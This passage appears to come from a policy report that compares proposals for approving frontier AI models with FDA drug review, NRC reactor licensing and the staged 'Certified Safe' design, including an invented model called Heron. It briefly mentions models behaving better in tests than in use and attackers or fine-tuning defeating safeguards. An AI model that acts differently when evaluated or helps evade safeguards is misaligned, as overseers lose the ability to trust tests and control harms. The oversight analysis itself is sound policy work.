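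A company can also ask the FDA for a written agreement on the design of a phase 3 trial. Once the trial has begun, the FDA can change the agreement without the company's consent only if it identifies a substantial scientific issue that is essential to judging the drug's safety or effectiveness.

After the first 30 days, a company can start a further drug trial as soon as it has sent the FDA the plan and obtained the ethics committee's approval. The FDA can stop the trial with a hold, but it does not have to approve the trial before it begins. These rules are looser than the sequence of phases suggests, and looser than the Ada Lovelace Institute's description of the FDA as approving trial designs before trials proceed.

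When a company applies to market a drug, the FDA has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. For a drug with a new active ingredient, it then aims to decide on approval within ten months, or six if the drug has priority because it could be a significant improvement on existing treatments. The FDA either approves the drug or sends a complete response letter, which lists the deficiencies that prevent approval. The company can correct them and resubmit, which starts a new review period of two or six months.

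| Stage | Time limit | If the FDA does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Application to begin human trials | 30 days | The trial may start |
| Company's answer to a clinical hold | 30 days | The trial stays on hold |
| Plan for a further trial | None | The trial may start once the ethics committee approves |
| Check that the marketing application is complete | 60 days | The full review goes ahead |
| Decision on a drug with a new active ingredient | 10 months, or 6 with priority, after the 60 days | The company cannot sell the drug |

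If the regulator doesn't respond by the deadline, therefore, the company can begin a trial on a limited number of volunteers under medical supervision, but it cannot sell the drug to the public. The 30-day window for AI models in the June 2026 executive order works like the top row of the table, although the next step for a model is release to outside partners.

Under a 1938 law, applications at the last stage, marketing, also took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA acted. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She doubted the evidence of its safety and repeatedly told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. Congress ended automatic approval in 1962 and also required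 companies to prove that their drugs worked. Kelsey was right to withhold approval, but the old rule had made public safety depend on one official's willingness to keep returning the application.

### What companies pay for, and how long they wait

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency committed itself to deciding most applications by target dates. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that Congress shortened the standard target from twelve months to ten in 1997. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress More Likely To* reports that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. It adds that the FDA promised to meet its targets for 90 percent of new drugs, though no law required it to.

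Company fees now pay for about half of the FDA's budget, and a full application costs a company more than $4 million. The AI Now Institute objects that the agency must regularly submit its budgets to these companies. An AI regulator with only a handful of companies to charge would be even more exposed to pressure from them.

In 2024 the FDA's drug centre approved 50 novel drugs, 47 of them by their target dates and 37 in the first round of review. The last figure overstates how often applications succeed in the first round, because it leaves out drugs that the agency turned down and had not approved by the end of the year. In 2014, Sacks and colleagues at the FDA avoided this problem by following 302 applications for new drugs submitted between 2000 and 2012. The agency approved half of them in the first round and almost three quarters eventually. The drugs that succeeded only after a resubmission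 took a median of 435 days longer.

A company can wait more than two years without the FDA missing a deadline, because each resubmission gets its own deadline. Figures on AI reviews would need to include the total time from first submission to final decision as well as the share of deadlines met.

In June 2025 the FDA announced a program to review selected drugs in one or two months. Companies must send manufacturing data and draft labels at least 60 days before the final application, so the FDA does some of the review before the official review period begins.

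### Approvals just before a deadline

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, studied whether deadlines make reviewers approve drugs they would otherwise have examined for longer. They used approval times for all new active ingredients that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004 to compare the timing of decisions before and after the 1992 law. They then checked which drugs later had safety problems.

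The deadlines led the FDA to concentrate approvals in the weeks just before a decision was due. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious. Their makers were also more likely to stop selling at least one form of the drug, such as a particular tablet strength.

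Companies withdraw few drugs, so these estimates are very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8, which is compatible with a small or very large effect. FDA officials disputed the data and the conclusion in a letter to the journal. Carpenter and colleagues responded with a reanalysis and maintained their main finding.

The study could not assign drugs to deadlines at random, so the deadlines may not have caused the problems. Reviewers can approve a straightforward drug early, while a drug with worrying data can take until the deadline, and such drugs might have caused more problems however long the review had lasted. But the crowding of decisions before the deadline is hard to explain without the deadline, and it shows that the targets changed officials' behaviour.

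In 2012, Carpenter and three other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Evidence from the FDA's expert committees also suggested that deadlines may cut short deliberation late in a review. This makes it more plausible that haste caused the safety problems, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

The FDA was never legally obliged to approve a drug because time had run out. Its reviewers could send a complete response letter declining approval, miss the target date, or extend it by three months if the company submitted important new material. If deadlines still led to worse approvals, the pressure probably came from the expectations of companies, patients and Congress. AI testers would face more pressure if models were released automatically at the end of a review, because a tester who needed another week would have to stop the release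 instead of just withholding approval.

### When officials overrule their advisers

The FDA often asks outside experts about difficult drugs but does not have to follow their advice. The best-known recent case is aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen stopped two phase 3 trials in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. After analysing more data, it reported that patients on a high dose in one trial had declined more slowly. The other trial still showed no benefit.

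In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that aducanumab worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. The FDA approved the drug anyway on June 7, 2021, the extended target date. It used a different route, accelerated approval, on the grounds that the drug removed amyloid plaques from the brain and that this was reasonably likely to help patients. The FDA had not asked the committee to vote on using plaques as a surrogate endpoint. Three committee members resigned after the approval.

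The FDA changed the basis for approval after its expert advisers had voted, so nobody independent examined the argument that decided the case. Officials sometimes have good reasons to disagree with advisers, and later drugs that remove amyloid did slow the disease modestly in large trials. A congressional inquiry in 2022 found that FDA staff and Biogen had held at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in one year, and that the agency had not properly documented all its contacts. Early meetings help a company run the right trial, but this much contact can make reviewers feel responsible for the product's success.

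Doctors and insurers kept the drug from being widely used. Many hospitals declined to use it, Medicare largely limited coverage to patients in clinical trials, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024. The AI Now Institute calls such refusals an important second line of defence and notes that AI has little comparable. A bank that declines to buy a model is still exposed to criminals who use it.

The FDA had required another trial to confirm aducanumab's benefit, but companies often fail to provide evidence they promise to collect after approval. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to carry out further studies five years later. An AI regulator that approved a model on condition of more testing would need a way to restrict the model if the developer never provided the results.

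### Approving changes in advance

A medicine keeps the same active ingredient after approval, but medical software makers want to update their products often. Requiring a new application for every update would be slow, while letting companies decide which updates matter would repeat the mistake the FAA made with the Boeing 737 MAX. For medical devices that use AI, the FDA has a third option, the predetermined change control plan. Congress explicitly authorized these plans in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

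The manufacturer submits the plan with its application for the device. In the plan, the manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the agreed method. A change outside the plan may need a new submission.

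Suppose a hospital uses software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. The plan might let the manufacturer retrain the software on images from new types of scanner, provided the updated version still finds at least 95 percent of strokes in a fixed set of test images. If the update finds only 93 percent, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. The manufacturer also could not use the plan to sell the software for detecting tumours, because that would be a new use.

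The method works because the company and the regulator agree on the limits before the company has an update it is eager to sell. A similar plan could let an AI developer fix bugs, reduce unnecessary refusals or add a language without another full review. It would be a poor way to approve new tools or further reinforcement learning, because these can give a model abilities that the original tests did not cover. Every update would also have to be compared with both the version that officials approved and the latest version.

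The FDA has a faster procedure for ordinary medical devices, known as 510(k), in which a manufacturer can argue that its device is similar to one already on the market. The Ada Lovelace Institute points to reviews that found "predicate creep", in which each generation resembled the last but the devices gradually drifted away from the use officials had originally approved. The European code's exemption for models similar to a "safe reference model" could allow the same drift.

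### Does the comparison with drugs hold?

Daniel Carpenter, the Harvard political scientist who led the deadline study, has also examined whether drug approval is a good model for frontier AI. In their 2024 paper, he and Carson Ezell explain that drug approval is strong because it combines compulsory tests with a veto. Companies run more trials than they otherwise would because the regulator is harder to convince than their own managers. They also want to keep the regulator's trust because their future profits depend on drugs it has yet to approve. AI developers release new models every few months, so they would have a similar reason to behave well.

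Carpenter and Ezell nevertheless doubt that the conditions for such a system exist yet, though they stress that they have not shown it to be impossible. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute had already dealt with several of the same problems, though not in response to their paper.

It is harder to define what a regulator would be approving with an AI model than with a drug. A drug is an identifiable molecule, so officials can combine reports from thousands of patients who took the same thing. Developers and users keep modifying AI models, so a test of one version may reveal little about another. The AI Now Institute largely agrees, and thinks FDA-style review works best for finished applications because nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance. For the underlying models, it suggests borrowing from financial regulation.

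The Ada Lovelace Institute instead wants an approval gate for the model itself, because a flaw in the model can spread to every product built on it. It also wants a second gate for high-risk uses. The better stage for review depends on the harm. A regulator can judge a biased hiring tool only once it knows how employers will use it. The case for reviewing the model is stronger for the catastrophic risks in the state laws, because if a model can guide someone through making a pathogen, waiting for a finished application would be too late.

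Evidence is a harder problem. Drug reviewers know that many medicines damage the liver, and they know how to measure the damage and roughly how often to expect it. If a side effect affects one patient in 1,000, a trial with 3,000 people taking the drug has about a 95 percent chance of producing at least one case (1 − 0.999^3000). Carpenter and Ezell argue that with AI, experts may be unable to assign probabilities to the harms they can name, and that there may be other harms nobody has imagined. They compare this with the financial stress tests before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better in a test than in use.

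Deliberate misuse makes sampling even less informative. An attacker can search for the one prompt in a million that defeats a model's safeguards and then use it repeatedly, whereas drug side effects occur without anyone looking for vulnerable patients. A low failure rate in ordinary testing is therefore weak evidence of safety against attackers.

Supporters of approval reply that regulation helped create the science of drug testing. The AI Now Institute cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that little was known about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The Ada Lovelace Institute adds that the FDA starts with broad criteria for a novel product and makes them more specific as evidence comes in. This is a good argument for compulsory testing but a less convincing one for an immediate veto, because the first decisions would rest on immature tests,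 and a regulator could easily refuse a safe model or approve a dangerous one.

Drug reviewers also weigh harm against benefit, which is why they approve cancer treatments with severe side effects. Most proposals for AI review include only tests for danger. The AI Now Institute wants developers to also show what their systems are good for. That would be very difficult for a general-purpose model, but without some estimate of the benefits, a regulator cannot tell how much the public loses from a delayed release.

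The last major objection is that review before release can come too late. An abandoned drug usually does no harm, but a thief can steal an unreleased model and run it. The attack on Hugging Face showed that models can also do damage while their developer is still testing them. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes that developers notify regulators before large training runs, and would place approval gates late enough for officials to identify a risk but before it spreads. The nearest equivalent in the drug system is the application to begin human trials. Officials could ask for evidence before a developer gives a new model to its own staff or connects it to the internet, and limit how widely it could be used until they had seen more evidence.

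Any such rule would need enforcement, and a laboratory might train a model without telling anyone. By contrast, a company that secretly developed a drug would struggle to sell it through pharmacies or get insurers to pay for it. Carpenter and Ezell think the huge amount of computation involved could make frontier training visible to regulators, at least while training remains expensive. Developers could still move to countries with weaker rules. Stricter American standards for medicines did not simply drive developers abroad, and Europe moved towards those standards, but a dangerous model can cross borders much more easily than a pill.

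Carpenter and Ezell suggest learning from lighter rules, such as registration and incident reporting, before deciding on full approval. They acknowledge that this could fail badly if a catastrophe happens first. Congress gave the FDA its power to review drugs before sale only after a poisonous medicine had killed more than 100 people in 1937.

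## What does nuclear licensing show about approving a project in steps?

A nuclear plant costs billions of dollars before it sells any electricity, so its owner wants to know early whether the regulator will let it run. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors in the United States, originally gave one permission to build a plant and another to operate it. Since 1989, companies have also been able to get separate approvals for the site and the design, followed by a single licence to build and operate the plant.

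### Why two permissions gave little certainty

Under the older procedure, a company applies for a construction permit with only a preliminary safety analysis, because it hasn't finished the design. The permit does not approve the safety of any design feature unless the company specifically requests that approval (Burdick, 2021, *Available NRC Licensing Pathways and Associated Hearing Processes*). When the plant is nearly complete, the company submits a final analysis and applies for an operating licence, and opponents can request another hearing.

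The procedure could work, since all 92 commercial reactors running in the United States in 2022 had been licensed through it, according to POWER Magazine's *Vogtle 3 Gets NRC’s Approval to Begin Operation*. But a serious dispute could arise after the owner had paid to build the plant. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost roughly $6 billion and never entered commercial operation, largely because local and state officials refused to take part in its evacuation plan.

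The NRC added the newer procedure, Part 52, to make licensing more predictable. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes the separate approvals.

| Approval | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Early site permit | Whether the location is suitable, including earthquakes, nearby population, environmental effects and emergency planning | Which reactor will stand there |
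| Design certification | Whether an essentially complete standard design is safe | The parts that depend on the site |
| Combined licence | Whether the company may build the plant, and on what conditions it may operate it | Whether the finished plant matches the licence |
| Finding before operation | Whether the finished plant meets criteria set in the licence | How well the company runs it |

A site permit lasts 10 to 20 years and can be renewed. A design certification was originally valid for 15 years. A company can skip either and have the NRC examine everything when it applies for the combined licence.

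### How finality works

Finality means a matter settled at one stage stays settled at the next unless there is a stated reason to reopen it. According to the American Nuclear Society, a utility that chooses a certified design does not have to address the issues the certification resolved.

The approvals fit together because each one states its limits. A site permit lists the site's characteristics and the range of reactor designs it can accept. eCFR's *Combined Licenses*, the current text of the rules, then requires the company to show that its reactor falls within that range or ask for a variance. A mismatch therefore reopens one question rather than the whole permit.

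A design certification is especially hard to change because the NRC issues it as a regulation. The agency can modify a certified design only if the design broke the rules in force when the NRC certified it, or if a change is necessary to adequately protect the public. A reviewer cannot require a change just because it would improve the design.

Finality also restricts the company, which needs the NRC's permission to depart from the most important parts of the certified design, even when the change is an improvement.

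### The tests agreed in advance

The last step before operation depends on a list of inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAAC). Each entry lists what the company must check and what result counts as a pass. By law the list must be "necessary and sufficient" to show that the company has built the plant, and will operate it, in line with its licence.

*10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report* (Nist and Lopez-Santiago, 2024), an NRC review, describes how the NRC decides whether a plant can load fuel. The company carries out every check and notifies the NRC as it completes each one. NRC staff review all the notifications and inspect a sample of the work. When all the checks are complete, the NRC decides whether the plant has met all the criteria, and the company cannot load fuel until the NRC finds that it has. Opponents can get a hearing at this point only by showing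 that the plant fails a criterion.

This narrows the final decision to questions that have an answer. But the company has to satisfy the exact wording, and the NRC review found many places where the wording was poor:

- One test specified nitrogen as the pressurising gas. Compressed air would have worked just as well and was available sooner, but the company needed a licence amendment to use it.
- A protective coating had to have a density of at least 100 pounds per cubic foot. One batch measured 99.88, and the company had to write a report to justify using it.
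- The company had to inspect certain cable sheaths in their final position before loading fuel, although workers could install them only after loading it.
- The company thought that one check on security barriers covered only how they were arranged. The NRC also wanted proof that they worked.

The first three wasted time, but the last is more worrying because two parties can agree on a test years in advance without agreeing on its purpose.

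### The AP1000 at Vogtle

The expansion of the Vogtle plant in Georgia, where Southern Nuclear built two Westinghouse AP1000 reactors, was the first project to go through the whole procedure. The NRC had certified the AP1000 in 2006, but Westinghouse then revised the design. Southern applied for its combined licence in March 2008. Its site permit dated from August 2009 and was amended three times in 2010. The NRC certified the revised design only at the end of 2011 and issued the combined licence on February 10, 2012.

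The changes continued during construction. By August 2023 the NRC had completed 222 licensing actions for the two reactors, including 195 licence amendments, or about 17 amendments a year. More than half of the amendments also required an exemption from the certified design. Some reflected engineering changes, but others did not. One corrected editorial errors, and a change to a bibliography could need approval because the whole document had protected status.

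At Vogtle, the NRC had to review changes that plainly didn't matter. The opposite happened with the Boeing 737 MAX, where the company decided for itself that a dangerous change was minor. The NRC later agreed on criteria that Southern could use to decide whether changes to some of the protected material needed approval. This seems a sensible compromise as long as the regulator writes the criteria.

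The average time to review an amendment rose from 164 days in 2013 to 250 in 2016. Managers then set a target of finishing 90 percent of reviews within 180 days. Reviews got faster, but only 63 percent of all the Vogtle amendments took less than 180 days. The NRC still met the date Southern had asked for in most cases. Southern could also ask to go ahead with a change during the review, provided it would undo the work if the NRC refused the amendment.

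The final step was quick. Southern reported on July 29, 2022, that the first reactor had passed every check, and five days later the NRC allowed it to operate. The NRC took eight days for the second reactor. Amendments had cut the first reactor's list from 875 checks to 398, mostly by combining or deleting entries.

Nist and Lopez-Santiago conclude that the NRC did not unnecessarily delay construction. The agency was judging itself, but the company's complaints are fairly mild. In the presentation *Lessons Learned from Part 52 Implementation*, Roberts, the Southern manager responsible for the checks, mainly asks for faster handling of changes with little safety significance and for less redundant detail in the checks.

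The NRC charged Southern for about 320,000 staff hours, or some $90 million at around $280 an hour. Southern also had to pay its own staff to prepare the paperwork. The two reactors cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate, so review fees account for almost none of the overrun. A licence did not guarantee a working plant either. The NRC licensed two more AP1000s at V.C. Summer in South Carolina in March 2012, but their owner stopped building them in 2017.

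### NuScale's first design

In 2008, NuScale began working towards approval of a small reactor that a factory could build in modules, and it applied for certification in 2016, according to *Where's my small nuclear reactor* (2023). The NRC completed a favourable technical review in August 2020. The regulation certifying the design, *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023), took effect two and a half years later, on February 21, 2023.

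The company said it had spent more than $500 million and 2 million hours of work on the application, according to Canary Media's *A small modular nuclear reactor just got US approval*. The NRC's approval still left out three technical issues, including whether unstable flow could damage the steam generator's tubes. Anyone who wants to build the design must resolve those issues.

By the time the certification of NuScale's 50-megawatt module took effect, the company had already applied for approval of a 77-megawatt version, which it wanted to sell in plants of six modules instead of up to twelve. The larger module needed a new review. According to IEER (2023), a research group critical of the design, NRC staff began part of that review before formally accepting the application, but warned that this was at the company's own risk.

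The first review was still useful because the two designs have a lot in common. The NRC approved the larger design in May 2025, two months ahead of schedule and less than two and a half years after NuScale applied. This time the company had asked for a standard design approval, which is quicker because the NRC doesn't have to issue a regulation. The approval binds the NRC's staff in later reviews but not its commissioners.

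### Britain's voluntary assessment

Britain also assesses a reactor's design separately from its site, but approval of the design is not binding in the same way. In the Generic Design Assessment, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) examines safety and security while the Environment Agency examines pollution and waste. A reactor company normally asks for the assessment, and the government's energy department must then request it from the regulators.

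| Step | Usual length | What the regulators do | What they issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Initiation | 12 months | Agree the scope and timetable | A statement of findings |
| 2. Fundamental assessment | 12 months | Look for basic problems in the design | A public statement |
| 3. Detailed assessment | 24 months | Examine the design in the detail needed to start safety-significant construction | A public statement and, if the design is acceptable, the final acceptances |

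The lengths come from ONR (2024). The final acceptances are ONR's Design Acceptance Confirmation and the Environment Agency's Statement of Design Acceptability. The public can comment throughout, and the company must publish its main documents.

A company can also stop after the second step and leave the detailed assessment until somebody wants to build on a particular site. It gets an early opinion for less money, but a serious problem may emerge later. Two of the small reactors in the process, the SMR-300 and the BWRX-300, did this.

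The assessment does not replace a site licence. Under ONR's licensing procedure, a Design Acceptance Confirmation is neither a precondition for a licence nor a guarantee of one. The regulators also pass unresolved matters to the future operator as "assessment findings". For example, in *Management systems for the UK HPR1000 design*, part of its review of the Chinese-designed reactor, the Environment Agency told the future operator to set up arrangements for managing the commitments and assumptions that remained from the review.

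The British approach gives a developer less legal protection than an American certification, but it leaves the regulator freer to act on what it learns later. Companies evidently still consider the British review worthwhile. In September 2026 the government put X-energy's Xe-100 reactor into the process, which X-energy (2026) expects to take about three years. The company hopes to reuse documents that the NRC has already reviewed.

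### New deadlines in the United States

Congress and the president have since pressed the NRC to decide faster. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 gave it 25 months to decide on certain combined licences that reuse a certified design at an existing nuclear site. In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to set an 18-month limit for new reactors generally, well below the usual review times.

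The NRC is still rewriting its rules. In July 2026 it proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). In October it finalised a rule that lets companies reuse test data from military and Energy Department reactors. A November rule sets time limits of 6, 12 or 18 months for contested hearings. *Navigating Nuclear* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that applications relying on an earlier final approval, which already spares them from rearguing settled issues, generally get the shorter limits.

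The NRC finished its safety review of TerraPower's Kemmerer reactor in Wyoming in December 2025, after about 18 months instead of the planned 27. NuScale's early approval in May 2025 is weak evidence of the effect of Trump's order, because the NRC issued the approval within days of his signing it. None of these reactors has operated yet, so it is too soon to know whether the faster reviews missed anything.

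The NRC is also losing staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most senior and experienced people, and the White House proposed cutting nearly 200 more posts, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule*. In November the agency narrowed the role of the independent committee that advises it on reactor safety. Meeting a deadline is weaker evidence of efficiency when the agency has fewer experts and less outside advice.

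### When an early approval is worth having

An early binding approval lets a developer spend money without fearing that the regulator will reverse its decision. The approval is much less useful if the developer then changes its plans, as NuScale did. TerraPower, whose reactor is the first of its kind, chose the older procedure, which requires two permissions but lets a company start building before it has finished the design.

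Binding approvals also make it harder to act on what is learned later. The commissioners voted four to one to license Vogtle eleven months after the Fukushima disaster. The chairman, Gregory Jaczko, voted against because the licence did not require the company to adopt the safety improvements that would follow from the accident. The NRC was still able to order some of those improvements the next month. But it had to justify reopening the matter, whereas before the licence the company would have had to show that its plant was safe enough.

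Nobody has tried this kind of licensing on frontier models, so any account of how it would apply to them is inference. Three parts of a developer's programme look stable enough to approve early. The security of its data centres and model weights can stay much the same across several models, like a reactor site. The developer and reviewer can agree on test methods, including what counts as a failure, before either has seen a result. How the developer is organised, including who may stop a release and who reports incidents, need not change with every training run.

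The model itself is not stable enough to approve early. Its abilities emerge during training and can change with later updates, and the strength of its safeguards depends partly on what attackers have learned since the approval. An early certificate for either would soon no longer match the model, just as NuScale's certificate did not match the reactor it planned to build. Approval of both would have to come late and lapse when the model changed materially.

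Even the stable parts change faster than a reactor site does. A test that was hard last year may be too easy now, and a new kind of theft can defeat a security plan that was adequate when the reviewer approved it. An approval might make sense for a year, but not for 15. The nitrogen test at Vogtle also shows the risk of specifying too much detail. An agreement that named the exact prompts and software for a test would be out of date by the time the model was ready, so it would be better to specify the danger the test must detect and how much effort testers must put into finding it.

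## How could review of a frontier model be divided into stages?

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) is the fullest published design for staged approval of frontier models. Cole Salvador, then an undergraduate at Harvard College, adapted the FAA's procedure for certifying aircraft designs for use by a hypothetical regulator, the Federal AI Administration. A developer would need the regulator's permission before training a large model and again before releasing it, with other checks in between.

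The design covers any model a developer plans to train with more than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold that California and New York later put into law. No known model had reached it when Salvador wrote.

### Five phases

In the first phase, ideation, the developer talks informally to officials about what it wants to build and which features it could show to be safe. The phase ends with a report on how much computation the developer plans to use. A project below the computation threshold normally leaves the review process at this point. Officials can keep it under review if it is close to the threshold or has an unusual feature, such as a new architecture that gets more ability out of the same computation.

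In the second phase, before training, the regulator appoints a certification board for most projects. The board is made up of independent machine-learning experts, the senior officials and inspectors on the project, and any consultants the board asks for. It decides how closely to follow the project based on the developer's experience, the model's novelty and how soon the developer wants to release it. From then on, the board can accept or reject the developer's documents at each gate.

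The developer applies to the board for a training authorisation. The application contains:

- a full description of the model, its training data and its intended users;
- a timetable showing how much computation each kind of training will use;
- forecasts of what the model will be able to do at set points during training;
- the safety measures that will apply while training is under way;
- the security of every site where the company will train or store the model.

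If the board finds the forecasts implausible or the security too weak, the company cannot start training.

In the third phase, training, inspectors check that the developer is keeping to the authorisation. Meanwhile, the regulator draws up the certification basis, the list of requirements the finished model must meet, and the developer plans tests to prove that the model meets them.

Salvador wants each requirement to be specific and testable, and the full list to be enough to show that the model is ready for release. Aviation rules often work like this. One requires an airliner's emergency lights to work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. An AI rule could cap the rate of harmful answers on a named test. But a single number won't settle whether a model would help a novice make a pathogen, so the developer has to argue that it wouldn't, perhaps by listing the ways a novice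 could go about it and giving test results for each.

The regulator can also add conditions for abilities that appear during training. For example, if the model turned out to be able to browse the web by itself, the developer might have to show that the model follows websites' rules for automated visitors.

In the fourth phase, compliance, the developer runs the tests and submits results as they come in. The regulator has full access to the model, including its weights. It repeats a sample of the tests, preferably without telling the developer which ones, and can add its own. If the model fails a requirement, the developer can change the model or narrow the planned release. Narrowing the release will often take less work, because changing the model means repeating a large share of the tests.

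A model that passes gets a deployment card, which states the conditions under which the developer may release it. Deploying it in any other way is illegal. The card could allow access through an app but forbid publishing the weights. The regulator also issues instructions for continued safety, which govern the fifth phase, after deployment.

| Phase | Main document | Who reviews it | What approval allows | If the reviewer is not satisfied |
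|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Report on planned computation | The regulator's staff | The developer applies to train, or leaves the process if the model is small | Staff can keep a smaller but unusual model in the process |
| Before training | Application for a training authorisation | The board | Training | Training does not start |
| Training | Certification basis, test plan and finished model | The board and staff | Formal testing | Formal testing does not start; the board can also pause training |
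| Compliance | Test results and the arguments built on them | The board | Release on the terms of the deployment card | The developer supplies more evidence, changes the model or narrows the release |
| After deployment | Instructions for continued safety | Inspectors | The model stays in use | The regulator fines the developer, or suspends or revokes the certificate |

Writing the certification basis during training saves time, but by then the developer has seen how early versions of the model perform. If those versions appear dangerous in some way, the developer has a reason to argue for a softer requirement, and it knows more about the model than the regulator's officials do. The regulator could reduce this problem by fixing the general requirements before training and adding only special conditions afterwards.

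### Forecasting what a model will do

The forecasts are the most original part of the design. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and can test each one. Before training starts, the developer predicts a range for each of the model's test scores at several checkpoints. If a score falls outside its range, the developer has to revise the later forecasts. The board can require tighter security or, in an extreme case, pause the training. Salvador's example is a model that matches the best in the world a third of the way through training and is still improving quickly.

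This gives the developer a reason to forecast honestly, because predicting too much ability means paying for unnecessary safeguards, while predicting too little risks a pause.

Developers can base their forecasts on scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's size and training data to its average error in predicting text. A well-known version, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, is roughly

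L = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

where L is the error, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training data. For 100 billion weights and 17 trillion tokens, the formula gives an error of about 1.85. With ten times as many weights and the same data, it gives about 1.81. That small improvement takes ten times the computation, and the formula says nothing about whether the larger model can break into a power company's network. The developer needs a second, shakier estimate to get from error to ability, and Salvador accepts that this may miss abilities that appear suddenly.

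When a forecast proves inaccurate, the board still learns that the developer does not understand its model as well as it thought. Forecasts might therefore be worth requiring even under a regime with no power to stop training.

### An invented model in 2026

Suppose a company starts work on a model called Heron in January 2026. On February 2 it reports that it plans to use 3 × 10^26 FLOP, three times the threshold. The regulator appoints a board, which spends six weeks on the application and authorises training on March 16. The company expects to finish training on July 10.

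The company has forecast that Heron will solve 30 to 40 percent of a set of hacking tasks halfway through training and 45 to 55 percent at the end. On May 13, the halfway checkpoint solves 52 percent. The company now expects a final score of 70 to 80 percent. The board decides that the data centre is not secure enough for such a model and pauses the run for two weeks while the company moves it to a better-protected site. Training ends on July 24.

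By then the two sides have agreed on 60 requirements, including a special condition on hacking. The company starts the formal tests, and the regulator secretly picks ten to repeat. The company had planned to let business customers fine-tune Heron on their own data, but testers checking one requirement find that a customer could use this to remove the model's safeguards. The company drops fine-tuning from the release instead of retraining the model. On September 14 the board issues a card that allows access through an app and a paid connection, without fine-tuning.

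The whole process has taken 32 weeks from the report in February, but the company would have spent much of that time on training and testing anyway. Review clearly added the six-week wait for authorisation and the two-week pause, plus any extra time the formal tests took compared with the company's own. These durations are invented. *Certified Safe* sets no time limit for the board, so a slow board could delay Heron indefinitely.

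In October the company trains Heron to resist a newly discovered way around its safeguards. The company notifies the regulator, which retests a sample of the requirements while the model stays on sale. In November the company wants to release Heron 1.1, which has had more reinforcement learning and is better at programming. The design's requirements for this release are much less clear.

### A design for slower releases

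Salvador assumed that each developer would release a new generation every one to two years, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4. He expected the regulator to handle only a few projects a year, so his plan could give each one its own board and plenty of attention.

The industry now moves much faster. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the median time between changes in the capability lead was about seven weeks from February 2024 to June 2026. At that rate, the lead would have changed four or five times during Heron's 32 weeks. OpenAI alone released GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

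A new leader every seven weeks means about seven leading models a year, in addition to the strong models that never take the lead. A regulator would need several boards working at once, and enough experts to fill them. The seven-week figure somewhat overstates the problem, because the lead passes between several companies whose reviews could run at the same time, and a new leader may be only slightly better than the last.

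Faster releases help the regulator in one respect, because a company that expects to need another approval within months has more to lose by deceiving it than one that applies every two years.

The regulator could also avoid examining the same things repeatedly. Salvador's proposal would let it certify a data centre in advance, up to a stated level of security, and publish standard ways of proving common requirements. If a company used the same site and test methods for its next three models, each application could deal mostly with the model. As with a reactor site, these questions would stay settled until there was a reason to reopen them.

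### Which update needs a new approval?

*Certified Safe* would let developers fine-tune a released model against known threats once they have notified the regulator, so that repairs aren't delayed. It also suggests that small changes to existing models might not need a board, but it doesn't specify how small a change must be, which is the hardest part of the rule to write.

Anthropic (2026) offered a clearer test in the *Advanced AI Framework*, its June proposals for lawmakers. A developer would have to publish a new system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for the general release of a model materially more capable in any of four areas of danger than anything it had released before. The developer would also have to publish one for a release with materially weaker safeguards than those on an earlier model of similar or greater ability. Heron's October repair would not need a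 new card, but Heron 1.1 would if its programming skill made it materially better at hacking.

Like Europe's exemption for models similar to a "safe reference model", this test could let a company make a large change through a series of small ones. Anthropic's framework partly deals with this by also requiring a risk report on all the company's models at least every six months.

The test also omits changes in what a model can access. A model that could only answer questions in January might be able to run programs and send emails in March without further training. Under *Certified Safe*, anything outside the deployment card needs permission, so the card would cover this change if it listed the permitted tools and users. A workable rule would combine the two approaches and require new approval when tests show a material rise in a dangerous ability, when the safeguards become weaker, or when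 the developer wants to go beyond the card. For other updates, the developer could simply give notice.

The regulator could specify a short set of tests to run on every update, with scores that automatically trigger a review. Otherwise, the developer might be left to decide whether a rise is material, as Boeing was with MCAS.

### A gate before employees use the model

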